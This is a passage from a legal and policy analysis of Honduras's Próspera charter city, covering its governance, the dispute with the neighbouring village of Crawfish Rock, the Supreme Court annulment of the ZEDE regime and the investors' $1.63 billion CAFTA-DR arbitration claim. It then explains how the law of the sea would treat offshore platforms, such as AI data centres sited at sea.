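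Residents gain other powers as their numbers grow. At 1,000 residents, CAMP may appoint an ombudsman to check that the council respects the charter and the residents' bill of rights, and residents can replace the ombudsman by referendum. At 10,000, they can repeal any rule by referendum. This protects them, but they can only repeal rules, not write new ones. Brimen and colleagues intend this limit because they distrust what a majority might enact. Unless the council agrees sooner, residents cannot vote to amend the charter until after 2054.

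The council was an attempt to soften the Organic Law, which gave the Technical Secretary nearly all local power. The National Lawyers Guild, an American legal association, had criticised this in 2014. Próspera's lawyers found that the law let the Technical Secretary set up trusts and appoint assistants, so they made the council a trust and its members his assistants. The council limited his power, but in the zone's early years the power he lost went mostly to the company.

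### Crawfish Rock

The zone's first plot lies beside Crawfish Rock, a village of English-speaking people of African descent on Roatán's north shore. Residents complained that the developer had not properly consulted them before setting up the zone. They also feared that the state would take their land to expand it.

The law had not required anyone to ask them. Under the Organic Law, a ZEDE in a densely populated area needed local approval in a plebiscite, while one in a thinly populated area needed only a certificate from the national statistics institute that few people lived there. Congress had already opened such thinly populated areas along the Caribbean coast to ZEDEs, so an owner there could bring land into the system with a notarized declaration and CAMP's approval. Whether a plebiscite was needed depended on how many people lived in the area, regardless of how a large development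 might affect a village next door.

CAMP authorised the zone on 29 December 2017, the same day it received the formal application, after months of discussions with the developer. The investors say they sought the support of nearby villages, though the law didn't require it, and they point to letters of support from the mayor of Roatán and the governor of the Bay Islands. Those letters date from March and April 2019, more than a year after the authorisation. They show that local politicians welcomed the project, but not that anyone in Crawfish Rock agreed to it beforehand.

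The developer built a well system that brought running water to homes in the village in 2019, and it paid for after-school classes and transport to schools elsewhere. Brimen and colleagues nonetheless list the neglect of local support among their mistakes. They describe it mainly as a failure to build a base that could defend the project against political attacks, rather than as a failure to give the village a part in the decision.

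The fear of expropriation had a basis in the statute. Article 28 allowed the state, acting through a ZEDE and with CAMP's approval, to expropriate land it considered necessary for the zone's development or expansion. The owner received compensation and could object through arbitration at the zone's expense. But no interim order could halt the process, and ownership transferred as soon as the compensation was in a trust or with a court, so a family could lose its home while still disputing whether the expropriation was lawful.

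In August 2020 Próspera adopted a resolution rejecting expropriation. A month later a standing committee of CAMP issued a rule for all the zones, CAMP's *Normativa ZEDE No. 002-2020* (2020), which declared that no ZEDE could expropriate land outside its own boundaries. CAMP would accept expropriated land for an expansion only if the state was the developer and nobody lived there, and it would not accept land from which the lawful occupants had been evicted. Land inside a zone could still be expropriated for essential public works, on conditions that included paying at least the market price.

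Under CAMP's policy, Crawfish Rock was safe because it was an inhabited village next to a private project. But Article 28 stayed in the statute, and the committee, which had issued the policy in an afternoon, could withdraw it just as quickly. The villagers could not vote for the committee's members and had no enforceable contract with the zone. Many understandably did not trust the restraint of people who had authorised the project without consulting them.

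### Consent by contract

Critics object that a private company should not make law for people who cannot vote it out. Próspera's defenders reply, as Romer did to the charge of colonialism, that residents choose to come and may leave. They can add that every resident signed the agreement of coexistence, while citizens of Honduras or France signed no such agreement. The Supreme Court upheld the ZEDE law in 2014 partly on the ground that living in a zone was voluntary.

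The reply works well for a foreign investor who has compared several countries and chosen Próspera. Physical residents also receive a promise that later rules will not harm them, which few governments offer. The reply is weaker for a local worker. The zone has a separate agreement for people who come only to earn money, with a fee of $10 for every ten days, and someone with few other job prospects may sign whatever lets them start work. Still, such a worker can refuse, and is probably better off having the option.

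People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock have signed no agreement with Próspera and have no vote in it, and leaving would mean giving up homes they had before the zone existed. Próspera's private remedies mostly do not cover them. Residents can sue a firm for breaking its chosen regulations, but the rules that Brimen and colleagues describe do not extend this right to neighbours. Landowners in the zone can trade rights to make noise or emit pollution, but villagers downwind have no such rights to trade. Even the special court that the National Congress of Honduras planned to protect individual rights was for people inside the zones.

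A defender could answer that people who live just outside any city have no vote for its mayor either, though they must put up with its traffic and smoke. The defender could add that Hondurans consented through their representatives, since 102 of the 128 members of Congress voted for the zones.

That argument is better than the appeal to contracts, but an ordinary town shares a legislature with its neighbours. If the town allows a factory to poison a river, people downstream can ask for a national law against it, and a simple majority can pass one. The ZEDE law exempted the zones from most national legislation and required a two-thirds majority to reapply any of it. It also offered investors guarantees meant to outlast a repeal, so one Congress had consented on behalf of voters for decades to come.

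The requirement for a two-thirds majority in Congress may also have hurt the zones. A government needed as many votes to tighten Próspera's environmental rules, or to give its neighbours a vote, as it did to abolish the system, so opponents who could assemble that majority had little reason to stop at reform.

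## How did Honduras withdraw Próspera's legal basis, and what can the investors recover?

The Honduran Supreme Court has ruled on charter cities three times. It struck down the first scheme in 2012, upheld the ZEDEs in 2014, and in 2024 declared that the ZEDE regime had been void from the beginning. By then Congress had repealed the ZEDE law, and Próspera's investors had begun a claim against Honduras. The press still puts the claim at nearly $11 billion, but the investors now ask for $1.63 billion or the return of their legal rights. If they win, Honduras can choose to pay them instead of restoring those rights.

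### The first scheme and its judges

More than 50 legal challenges to the first scheme reached the Supreme Court, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account from the opponents' side. An association of lawyers accused the president, the head of Congress and 126 deputies of treason. Four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber found that the scheme violated the constitution's principles on sovereignty and the form of government, and the full court agreed in October 2012.

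Two months later Congress removed the four judges. It passed the constitutional amendment for the ZEDEs in January 2013 and the Organic Law later that year. When a lawyer challenged the new zones in 2014, the court upheld them.

Opponents call the judges' removal a coup. The removal does weaken the 2014 ruling as evidence that the zones were constitutional, because the judges who heard the second case knew that colleagues had been removed after striking down the first scheme. Still, a foreign investor arriving in 2017 would have found a constitutional amendment, a statute and a Supreme Court ruling in favour of the zones, and it is hard to see what better assurance Honduran law could have offered.

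### The repeal that Congress never finished

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after campaigning to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress passed one decree that repealed the Organic Law with immediate effect and another to remove the ZEDE provisions from the constitution. A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority in two successive sessions of Congress. The second vote never succeeded, so the amendment never took effect.

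For the next two years, the constitution allowed ZEDEs but no statute governed how they were run. The repeal also made no provision for the zones that already existed. Honduras Próspera's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) argues that the old regime continued to apply to them. The Organic Law gives this argument some support, because it provided that if it was repealed, investors with a stability agreement would remain under it for the term of the agreement, which had to be at least ten years. The company asked the government to confirm that this still applied. According to the company, the economy minister met its lawyers and could not tell them what the zone's legal status was.

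The investors say officials meanwhile made the zone harder to use. The tax authority stopped processing requests for tax numbers from companies incorporated there. The commercial registry refused to record company minutes that mentioned transactions in Próspera, and some customs officers would not recognise the zone's own customs authority. If these allegations are true, the officials' conduct resembles the obstruction Romer described at Singapore's industrial parks.

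### Void from the beginning

A court case removed the ZEDEs' legal basis after Castro's supporters had failed to do so in Congress. The rector of the national university had challenged the ZEDEs in July 2021, before the election. In February 2024, a majority of the constitutional chamber ruled the whole regime unconstitutional. Because the judges were not unanimous, the case went to the full court, which agreed on 20 September 2024.

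The two-thirds rule protected the ZEDEs from a hostile Congress but not from a lawsuit. Putting the zones in the constitution did not protect them either, because the Honduran constitution forbids amendments to some of its articles, including those on national territory and the form of government. A court can therefore find an amendment unconstitutional.

The ruling goes further than the repeal because it applies from the outset (*ex tunc*). A repeal normally ends a law for the future and does not affect earlier contracts. If the ZEDE regime was never valid, Honduras can argue that CAMP had no power to approve Próspera and that the Technical Secretary had no power to sign a stability agreement on the state's behalf. Honduras already disputes that the agreement binds it.

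Honduras treats the ruling as final, and its lawyers told the arbitration tribunal that nobody can appeal it. The court also adopted the reasons Congress gave for repealing the law. Opponents of the zones can add that the judges were returning to the court's 2012 position, from before Congress intervened to change the court.

Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investors' full statement of their case, accuses Castro's government of stacking the court and then using it to bypass Congress. It calls the court's ruling arbitrary, procedurally irregular and contrary to basic principles of Honduran law.

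Both sides complain that politicians arranged the court's membership before the ruling that went against them. The complaint about 2012 is easier to assess because Congress removed four named judges within weeks of the decision. Neither complaint settles whether the zones were constitutional. For an investor, it matters more that a favourable ruling from the country's highest court held for only ten years.

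International law does not accept domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so Honduras also can't escape its treaty obligations simply because its own courts have struck down a law. Domestic law may still matter, because the tribunal has to decide what rights the investors had before it can find that Honduras took them away.

### The zone carries on

Próspera stayed open. The investors say that police forced their way onto company property in 2024, but that Honduras has not made the zone stop operating. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes the zone as consolidating its hold on Roatán despite the court rulings.

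The company has also kept raising money. Its latest funding round brought in $148.8 million after the government's measures began, and Coinbase Ventures, a cryptocurrency exchange's investment arm, joined in January 2025. Brimen, the chief executive, had hoped to raise $500 million by 2025 and blames the government for the shortfall.

Land that joined Próspera left the national property register, and Honduras has not arranged for it to return. Someone who bought a flat there may have a good record of the purchase in Próspera's registry, but the Supreme Court has said the regime behind that registry was never lawful. The investors admit this could reduce the value of their land, possibly to nothing.

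### Three claims

The claimants are the developer, its property company and the Próspera Arbitration Center, all American companies. They are suing under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The agreement allows investor–state arbitration, in which a foreign investor seeks compensation from a state before an international tribunal. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, administers the case.

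The investors' broadest claim is that Honduras failed to treat them fairly and equitably. They say it led them to expect at least 50 years to develop the zone and then destroyed that expectation. They have plenty of evidence that the state encouraged them. Honduras declared the ZEDEs a state priority in 2013 and promoted them abroad, and CAMP approved Próspera.

Some of the investors' later spending supports their claim less well. The developer amended its stability agreement on 18 November 2021, ten days before the election. By then the university's challenge was before the Supreme Court and Castro had promised repeal. The investors can fairly say that they relied on the state's promises when they spent money in 2019, but some of their spending in late 2021 looks more like a bet on the election. CAFTA-DR also ties fair treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, and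 lawyers disagree about whether disappointing an investor's expectations is enough to breach that standard.

The investors also claim expropriation. CAFTA-DR lets a state take foreign investors' property for a public purpose if it follows due process, does not discriminate and pays proper compensation. Honduras has left the company its land and buildings, but the investors say it took something more valuable, their rights under the ZEDE regime. This claim is a fallback in case Honduras maintains that those rights no longer exist, because the investors' main position is that the zone is still lawful.

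The investors' claim to legal stability rests indirectly on a treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, which they say guarantees Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability. CAFTA-DR's most-favoured-nation clause requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than investors from other countries in like circumstances, so the investors argue that Honduras owes them 50 years too. The Organic Law contained a similar clause for everyone operating in a ZEDE.

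The investors need the Kuwaiti guarantee because their own contract seems to offer much less. The ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) summarises the stability agreement as lasting until January 2064 or until ten years after the repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first. On that wording, it expires in April 2032. A factory might recover its cost in ten years, but a city developer would have collected very little of the expected profit by then.

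Honduras has reasonable grounds to resist this argument. Tribunals have disagreed about how far a most-favoured-nation clause lets an investor import a promise from another treaty. Honduras could also ask for an example of a Kuwaiti investor, in circumstances like Próspera's, that has received 50 years of stability.

### Whether to try the local courts first

Honduras first argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts. International law traditionally required this of foreigners with claims against a state. The ICSID Convention reverses that rule, but lets a member state require the use of local courts as a condition of its consent to arbitration.

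Honduras said that its 1988 decree approving the ICSID Convention already required investors to exhaust Honduran administrative and judicial procedures before arbitration. The requirement is in a paragraph that is easy to miss because it comes between the Convention's last article and the list of signatories. Honduras apparently never notified ICSID of the requirement, and there was no sign that it had relied on it in four earlier cases.

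The tribunal rejected the objection in February 2025. It was inclined to accept that the condition had been valid in 1988, but Honduras approved CAFTA-DR in 2005. That treaty requires investors to give up any right to start or continue local proceedings over the same measures before they go to arbitration. Honduras could not require a company both to finish its case in the Honduran courts and to abandon it, so the later treaty prevailed.

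The tribunal's second reason was that a challenge in the Honduran courts would be futile. Honduras had suggested that the investors ask the Supreme Court to strike down the 2022 decrees, but by the time of the tribunal's decision that court had declared the entire ZEDE regime void. That ruling, the most damaging to the zone, helped the investors by weakening one of Honduras's defences.

Honduras replied that the tribunal should consider only what the investors could have known when they filed their claim in December 2022. The tribunal instead considered everything known when it made its decision. It added that the 2022 date would have led to the same result, because the university's challenge was already pending. This second argument is less convincing, because the Supreme Court had upheld the zones once before and could have done so again. But the conflict with CAFTA-DR was enough to decide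 the matter.

Objections to a tribunal's jurisdiction sometimes end a case. *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another ICSID tribunal found it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim by JLL Capital, a Mexican company. As in the Próspera case, Honduras had argued that the investor should have used the local courts first, among other objections. The result is weak evidence about Próspera's case, because a Mexican company cannot sue under CAFTA-DR.

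### Essential security

In March 2026 the tribunal in Próspera's case refused to hear Honduras's remaining objections separately from the main dispute. Honduras can still raise those objections, but it has to defend the whole case at the same time, including the question of damages, and has lost the chance to end the case early and at lower cost.

One of these objections is that the dispute concerns Honduras's "essential security". CAFTA-DR allows a country to take measures that "it considers" necessary to protect its essential security interests. If those words make the state the sole judge of its own security, a tribunal can do little once a state invokes the exception. If the tribunal can check whether the state is acting in good faith, Honduras will have to explain what danger a small zone posed to the country.

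A government that shut down a laboratory training powerful AI models would find it much easier to name a security interest. If the exception is read broadly, the treaty could give the developer little protection when the host is most likely to act against it.

The tribunal also planned to visit the zone in October 2026. It is unclear whether the visit took place.

### From $10.6 billion to $1.63 billion

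In their December 2022 request for arbitration, the investors estimated their losses at several billion dollars at least, "and as high as US$ 10.775 billion". The estimate covered what they might lose over the whole guaranteed period if Honduras persisted and destroyed the rest of their investment. Press reports tend to quote the higher figure without these conditions. El Mostrador's headline still gave $10.7 billion in June 2026, eight months after the investors had asked for far less.

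Part of the confusion may be that the October 2025 memorial contains a similar number, $10.6 billion. This is what Berkeley Research Group, the consultancy that prepared the damages estimate, calculated for the average value of the company's own business plan. The plan dates from March 2020 and has four scenarios:

| Scenario | Acres by 2049 | Population by 2049 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
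| Conservative | 978 | 80,047 | $1.4 billion |
| Expected | 4,058 | 332,111 | $4.7 billion |
| Optimistic | 10,058 | 823,145 | $9.9 billion |
| Full upside | 30,058 | 1,646,939 | $26.4 billion |

The $10.6 billion is an unweighted average of the four scenarios. In the last one, the zone grows to about thirty times its present area and houses more than 1.6 million people. Without that scenario, the average falls to about $5.3 billion.

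The consultants based their damages estimate on the company's plans rather than on this average. They limited the project to 4,000 acres and tested the assumptions about income and population density against six other places, including Shenzhen, Singapore, Hong Kong and the DIFC. They then estimated what the company would earn from taxes, fees and land, and discounted future earnings at 9.37 per cent a year. At that rate, a dollar expected in 2049 is worth about 12 cents today.

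The result was $2.7 billion if everything succeeded. To allow for the possibility that it would not, the consultants gave each part of the project a chance of success:

| Part of the project | Acres | Value if successful | Chance of success | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase on Roatán | 750 | $1.1 billion | 69.8% | $770 million |
| Port and industrial park at La Ceiba, on the mainland | 385 | $297 million | 69.8% | $207 million |
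| Expansion on Roatán from 2029 | 2,865 | $1.3 billion | 48.7% | $630 million |

The expansion has a lower chance of success because it could begin only if the first phase succeeded. The first phase has a 69.8 per cent chance, and the expansion would have the same chance once begun, so the chance that both succeed is 48.7 per cent.

The last column adds up to about $1.6 billion. The consultants also assumed that if the project failed for reasons unrelated to the government, the company could still sell its property for $354 million. Weighting that by the 30.2 per cent chance of failure adds roughly $107 million. With unrounded figures, the expected value of the business is $1.69 billion.

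From this they subtracted what the company has left. They valued its property without the ZEDE regime at $65.4 million and took off $1.7 million for cash flows since 2022, leaving $63.7 million. Subtracting that from $1.69 billion gives the $1.63 billion that the investors claim. The investors also want $1 million for threats and damage to their reputation, and interest from the date of the award at four percentage points above a benchmark dollar rate. Those four points alone would add about $65 million in the first year.

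### Is $1.63 billion plausible?

The investors call this estimate highly conservative. It is, compared with the business plan, which predates the dispute and so wasn't written to inflate a claim. But several of the consultants' assumptions are generous.

The weakest assumption is probably the 69.8 per cent chance of success. It comes from American statistics on how many firms are still in business after five years, averaged over management and property companies and adjusted to exclude voluntary closures. Surviving is much easier than succeeding on the scale the consultants assume. A property firm that rents out a few buildings for five years counts as a survivor, whereas Próspera's first phase is supposed to become a city of 60,000 people with hospitals and a financial district. The investors nonetheless argue in their memorial that a company selling governance would be even more likely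 to survive than an ordinary management company.

The comparison with other places has a selection bias, since Shenzhen and Singapore are famous because they grew so fast. Including zones that attracted little investment would make the comparison fairer and lower the expected income and population.

The discount rate also favours the investors. Investors normally demand a higher return in a country with an unstable government, which makes future profits worth less today. The consultants halved this adjustment for Honduras because they judged that the zone's autonomy insulated it from the country's problems. They are entitled to leave out the repeal itself, because damages are meant to put the investors where they would have been without the breach. But even without the repeal, Próspera would have depended on Honduran ports, police and politicians, and on the government's willingness to respect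 its autonomy.

The low value of what remains is also questionable. After the repeal, the company raised more than twice the $63.7 million that the business is said to be worth without its legal regime. The new shareholders may have been paying partly for a share of any award, or for projects elsewhere. They may also have thought the zone had a better future than the company's lawyers now say.

How much the investors can recover also depends heavily on whether the tribunal accepts the 50-year period. If it accepted only the ten-year guarantee, it could reasonably refuse to count most of the profits in the table. The expansion on Roatán, for instance, would have begun just three years before that guarantee ended.

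Tribunals differ over how to value a business that has hardly started. Próspera's investors point to *Tethyan v. Pakistan*, in which the company won more than $4 billion for an early-stage mining project, and to *Devas v. India*, in which the investors won $740 million. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), by contrast, the tribunal declined to count the future profits of a landfill that had never opened and awarded roughly what the company had spent.

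Próspera falls somewhere between these cases, since it has tenants and sales but nothing like the city in its plans. The investors say they should recover at least the $166 million they have put in. If they win, an award closer to that sum than to $1.63 billion seems quite possible.

### A friendlier government

Honduras gave notice in February 2024 that it was leaving ICSID, and the withdrawal took effect that August. This did not end Próspera's case, because the ICSID Convention preserves consent to arbitration that a state gave before withdrawing. Investors can also still bring claims under CAFTA-DR, which lets them use the rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, instead of ICSID's.

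Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026. His National Party had created the zones, and he wanted foreign investors back. Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August, and the head of its central bank said that membership provides clear rules (El Heraldo, *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto*, 2026).

The zones themselves, however, were still legally void in late September (Cruz, 2026, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*). A president who wanted to restore them would presumably need Congress to amend the constitution again, with two thirds of its members in two sessions, because the Supreme Court annulled the constitutional provisions along with the statute. The new amendment could meet the same objection in court. Opponents are already preparing for such an attempt. Tercera Información wrote in October of popular movements organising against a renewed offensive to privatise parts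 of the country.

Relations with Próspera also remain difficult. In September the attorney general's office, which also defends Honduras in the arbitration, filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, after Próspera had sworn in a "civil prosecutor". The complaint does not establish that either person committed a crime. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that Próspera responded by proposing talks with the attorney general's office and other institutions.

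The dispute shows how awkward it is to operate under a law that the host country considers void. If the Organic Law, which provides for ZEDE prosecutors, still applies to Próspera, appointing one may have been routine, but if the law was never valid, the zone was claiming a power that belongs to the state.

### What an award could restore

The investors' first choice is restitution, meaning an order from the tribunal that Honduras recognise their rights for the whole guaranteed period and stop interfering with the zone. They would also want compensation for the years they have lost.

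The investors are unlikely to get the zone back through arbitration. CAFTA-DR allows a tribunal to order the restitution of property, but any such order must let the state pay money instead. It is also debatable whether a legal regime counts as property that a state can return. The stability agreement offers no obvious alternative, because its arbitration clause, as the ICSID decision quotes it, covers "claims for monetary damages".

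An award of money would also be easier to enforce than an order that Honduras restore a law. ICSID members must enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts, but they have no such duty to enforce an order to restore a law. No foreign court could run a registry on Roatán or make Honduran customs officers cooperate. Even the money could take years to collect, since much of a state's property abroad, such as its embassies, is immune from seizure.

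The claim may be worth more as a bargaining tool. If the investors won the full $1.63 billion, it would cost about $150 for every person in Honduras, so the government might prefer to offer them new legal rights in return for a smaller payment. But it could offer only what the constitution and the Supreme Court allowed, so the investors might have to accept an ordinary special economic zone in place of their former broad autonomy.

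Treaty protection is therefore much more useful to an investor mainly worried about losing money than to a company that needs to keep operating. The prospect of a claim did not stop Honduras from repealing the law in 2022. Próspera's investors filed their claim that December and were still waiting for a final award four years later. An AI developer in the same position might eventually recover the cost of its data centre, but by then its chips would be out of date and its competitors would be several generations of models ahead.

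## Which law applies to a platform at sea?

Próspera's investors depended on a host state that reversed its policy. Seasteaders hope to avoid this by settling where there is no host state, but the law of the sea gives them few ways to do so. Out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), the coastal state controls almost any platform that stands on the seabed. Farther out, a floating platform normally comes under the law of its flag state, the state that registered it. A platform without a flag has very little legal protection.

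### The zones

Most of the rules come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states concluded in 1982 and which took effect in 1994. It divides the sea into zones, mostly by distance from the coast:

- The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles. The coastal state has sovereignty here, much as it does on land. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage", but they must keep moving, apart from stops that belong to ordinary navigation or that an emergency makes necessary.
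- The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends up to 200 nautical miles. The coastal state controls natural resources, artificial islands and the production of energy from water, currents and winds. Other states keep the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables.
- The continental shelf is the seabed, not the water above it. It reaches 200 nautical miles, or farther where the land mass continues under the sea. The coastal state has exclusive rights over its natural resources and over drilling for any purpose.
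- The high seas are everything beyond the EEZs. Article 87 leaves all states free to sail, fish and build artificial islands there, with due regard for each other's interests. Article 89 bars any state from claiming sovereignty over any part of them.

Article 60 governs most of the cases that matter to a seastead. A coastal state has the exclusive right to build artificial islands in its EEZ, to authorise others to build them and to regulate their use. Its jurisdiction over them includes customs, taxes, health, safety and immigration. Article 80 applies the same rules to artificial islands on the continental shelf.

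The coastal state's right over installations and structures, such as a steel platform on legs, is slightly narrower. It covers only those that have an economic purpose or might interfere with the state's own rights in the zone. Oude Elferink (2013), in *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures*, attributes this limit mostly to maritime powers' wish to place military devices off other countries' coasts. A non-profit AI laboratory might try to use the gap by arguing that it had no economic purpose, but a commercial data centre could not make that argument.

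The freedom to build on the high seas belongs to states, so a company can use it only through one. A company called Del Complex proposed barges full of AI chips that would become sovereign states on the high seas, beyond the reach of American and European AI rules. The proposal is best treated as a thought experiment. McDonough Monroy (2023) applied the law of the sea to it in *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* and concluded that the barges would fall under the jurisdiction of the state that registered or deployed them, or else be stateless.

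### Ship or installation?

The coastal state controls an installation in its EEZ, while the flag state has most of the control over a ship there. The convention defines neither "installation" nor "ship", and negotiators tried several times to define "installation" and failed. According to Oude Elferink, the status of a mobile craft may depend on whether it has its own engine, how it operates and what activity a rule regulates. The same craft can also fall into different categories under different treaties, since a convention on oil pollution counts platforms as vessels.

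A company that wanted to avoid the coastal state's jurisdiction would therefore want a registered craft with an engine. Panthalassa, a startup in Portland, Oregon, is building something close to this. Peter Thiel, an early backer of the Seasteading Institute, led a large financing round for the company, according to Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) describes Panthalassa's wave-powered craft as self-propelled, with no mooring, and designed to operate hundreds of miles offshore. Each runs AI models on board and sends the results to land by satellite. The craft are meant to go that far out because the waves are stronger there, but the distance would also help them avoid the coastal state's jurisdiction.

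Closer to shore, a platform with an engine may still not count as a ship. If a data centre stayed in one spot for five years and used its engine only to hold position, the coastal state could reasonably call it an installation.

### One platform at four distances

Suppose a company wants to run an AI data centre with a staff of fifty on a platform at sea. The nearest country claims the full width of every maritime zone, and no other coast is close. The answers below leave out the home countries of the owners and staff, which can apply some of their laws, including tax laws, wherever the platform is.

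| Nautical miles from the coast | Fixed to the seabed | Floating under a foreign flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The coastal state may forbid, board and tax it | The same |
| 15 | The coastal state may forbid, board and tax it | The flag state has most of the control, unless the platform counts as an installation; the coastal state has limited powers, including over customs |
| 100 | The coastal state may forbid, board and tax it | As at 15 miles, but without the customs powers |
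| 250 | The coastal state, if its continental shelf extends this far; otherwise the state that authorised the platform | The flag state; other states may board only in exceptional cases |

At 5 miles from shore, a foreign flag gives a platform little protection. Innocent passage has to be "continuous and expeditious", so a data centre that stays at anchor doesn't qualify. Even a moving one might lose the right, because the convention's list of activities that make passage non-innocent ends with any activity that has no direct bearing on passage. The coastal state could order the platform to leave, or board it and apply its own law.

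A fixed platform 15 miles offshore is still under the coastal country's jurisdiction, because article 60 covers the whole EEZ. Thailand acted against a small seastead at about this distance in 2019. DSM Observer's *Seasteading provides an illuminating look at interpretation of law* (2020) points out that seasteaders have tended to treat the 12-mile limit as the end of a country's jurisdiction.

For a ship at 15 miles, the seasteaders are closer to being right. Most of the high seas rules on ships also apply in the EEZ, including the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, so the coastal state cannot tax a foreign ship just for being there. But out to 24 miles, the coastal state may act to prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws on its territory or in its territorial sea. It could stop a supply boat smuggling chips ashore, for example. Throughout the EEZ, it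 also has jurisdiction over the protection of the marine environment. The convention's definition of pollution includes harmful energy, so warm water from a cooling system could qualify.

The coastal state also has sovereign rights over energy from the water, currents and winds in its EEZ, so a ship that ran its chips on wave power there would probably need the state's permission. It would not need permission on this ground if it burned fuel from elsewhere.

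At 100 miles the customs powers no longer apply, but little else changes. If the country had never claimed an EEZ, the water would be high seas and a floating platform would be much freer, but a fixed one would not be, because a country has its continental shelf without having to claim it.

At 250 miles, the law depends on whether the platform stands on a country's continental shelf. Where the continental margin is wide, the shelf may extend to 350 miles, or in some places to 100 miles past the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep. A platform on that shelf would still need the coastal state's consent, even though the water around it is high seas. Beyond the shelf, the seabed is the "common heritage of mankind", and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. The convention has no detailed rules for a data centre fixed there. Oude Elferink suggests starting from article 60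 and from the rules on deep-sea mining installations, which require notice of construction and forbid blocking shipping lanes.

A floating platform 250 miles offshore has the most freedom the law of the sea offers. The coastal state has no right to forbid or tax it, so the platform's legal position depends almost entirely on the state whose flag it flies.

### With a flag and without one

Under article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas sails under one flag and is subject to the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, apart from exceptions in treaties. A foreign warship may board it only if a treaty allows it or there are reasonable grounds to suspect something listed in article 110. That list includes piracy and the slave trade, but not training a dangerous AI model.

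In return, the ship is subject to the flag state's law. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over the ship in "administrative, technical and social matters". If Panama banned training certain models on Panamanian ships, the ban would apply even 250 miles from any coast. The flag state can also remove the ship from its register or let another government's navy board it. In effect, the company again has a host state, which may have very little at stake in the company's success.

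A company would look for a lenient flag. McDonough Monroy suggests that Del Complex might do better to register its barges in a sympathetic jurisdiction, which is probably the strongest version of the seasteading plan. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but shipowners have long registered ships in countries where they do no other business. Changing flags is also much easier than moving a building out of a zone, so flag states have to compete for ships in roughly the way supporters of competitive government want.

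However, states with lenient registers are mostly small and open to pressure. In 2004 Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which run three of the largest registers, agreed to procedures for the United States to board their ships if it suspects them of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. A similar agreement for AI chips would not require a change to the convention.

Flying no flag is worse, because a warship may stop a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, send an officer to check its papers, and search it if doubts remain. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience gets no protection from either, because other states may treat it as stateless.

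The law is less clear on what the navy may do after the search. McDonough Monroy thinks that any state could then enforce its own laws on board. But article 110 itself allows only a visit and an examination, whereas the articles on piracy and unauthorised broadcasting expressly allow arrests and seizures. Article 110 also refers to ships, so it does not clearly cover a stateless installation. Still, this uncertainty would be little help to the crew, because a stateless ship has no government to complain if a navy exceeded its powers, as Liberia could for a Liberian ship.

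The rule on broadcasting should worry anyone planning an offshore AI service. In the 1960s, pirate radio stations broadcast to European listeners from ships and old sea forts. Article 109 now lets any state where people can receive such broadcasts prosecute those responsible and arrest them on the high seas, even aboard a foreign-flagged ship. The article does not cover an AI service that answers users' questions by satellite, because that is not a radio or television broadcast. But it is a precedent for limiting the flag state's exclusive control when people use ships to get around rules on land.

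### Could a platform become a state?

Some seasteaders want to found a country so that they don't need a flag, but they cannot do this by building an island. Under article 121, an island is a "naturally formed" area of land that stays above water at high tide. Artificial islands have no territorial sea or EEZ of their own. At most they get a safety zone, normally no more than 500 metres wide.

This does not quite prove that a platform can't be a state's territory. *Artificial Islands and Territory*, an article prompted by China's construction in the Spratly Islands, points out that the convention denies artificial islands maritime zones but does not cover territory. Article 89 does not fully settle the question either, since seasteaders could say that they are not yet a state and that they claim only their platform, not the sea under it.

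General international law is more discouraging for a seastead that seeks statehood. The usual criteria are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. A large seastead might meet all of them except territory. *Cascading Consequences of Sinking States* (2023) quotes the jurist James Crawford, who held that neither artificial islands nor ships can be the basis of a territorial state. The article argues that even existing states that lose their land to rising seas would be unlikely to keep their statehood on the basis of artificial islands alone. A seastead would have a weaker claim because it never had any land.

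Seasteaders can reply that recognition is political, and that Crawford's view would not matter much if enough governments treated a platform as a state. This reply has some merit, since no court grants statehood and Taiwan governs itself effectively although few governments recognise it.

But Taiwan has an army, more than 20 million people and an economy that other countries need. Coastal states also have little reason to encourage seasteads to become new countries in waters they now share. No state has recognised Sealand, a wartime fort in the North Sea whose occupants declared independence in 1967. Governments that regulate AI would have one more reason to refuse recognition to a platform whose purpose was to avoid that regulation.

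Recognition by one or two friendly states would achieve little, because it would not bind the rest. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, which depends on Turkish troops for its security. A company with a very valuable AI model might have more to offer a government than Sealand's owners did. But a government willing to recognise the company's platform as a state could more easily register it under its own flag, which other navies would already have to respect.

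### The United States and other outsiders

An American company can't escape article 60 on the grounds that the United States has never ratified the convention. The United States objects mainly to the rules on deep-sea mining. It accepts most of the others as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It claims its own EEZ, and in 2023 it announced the limits of its continental shelf beyond 200 miles. It is also party to earlier treaties, from 1958, on the high seas and the continental shelf.

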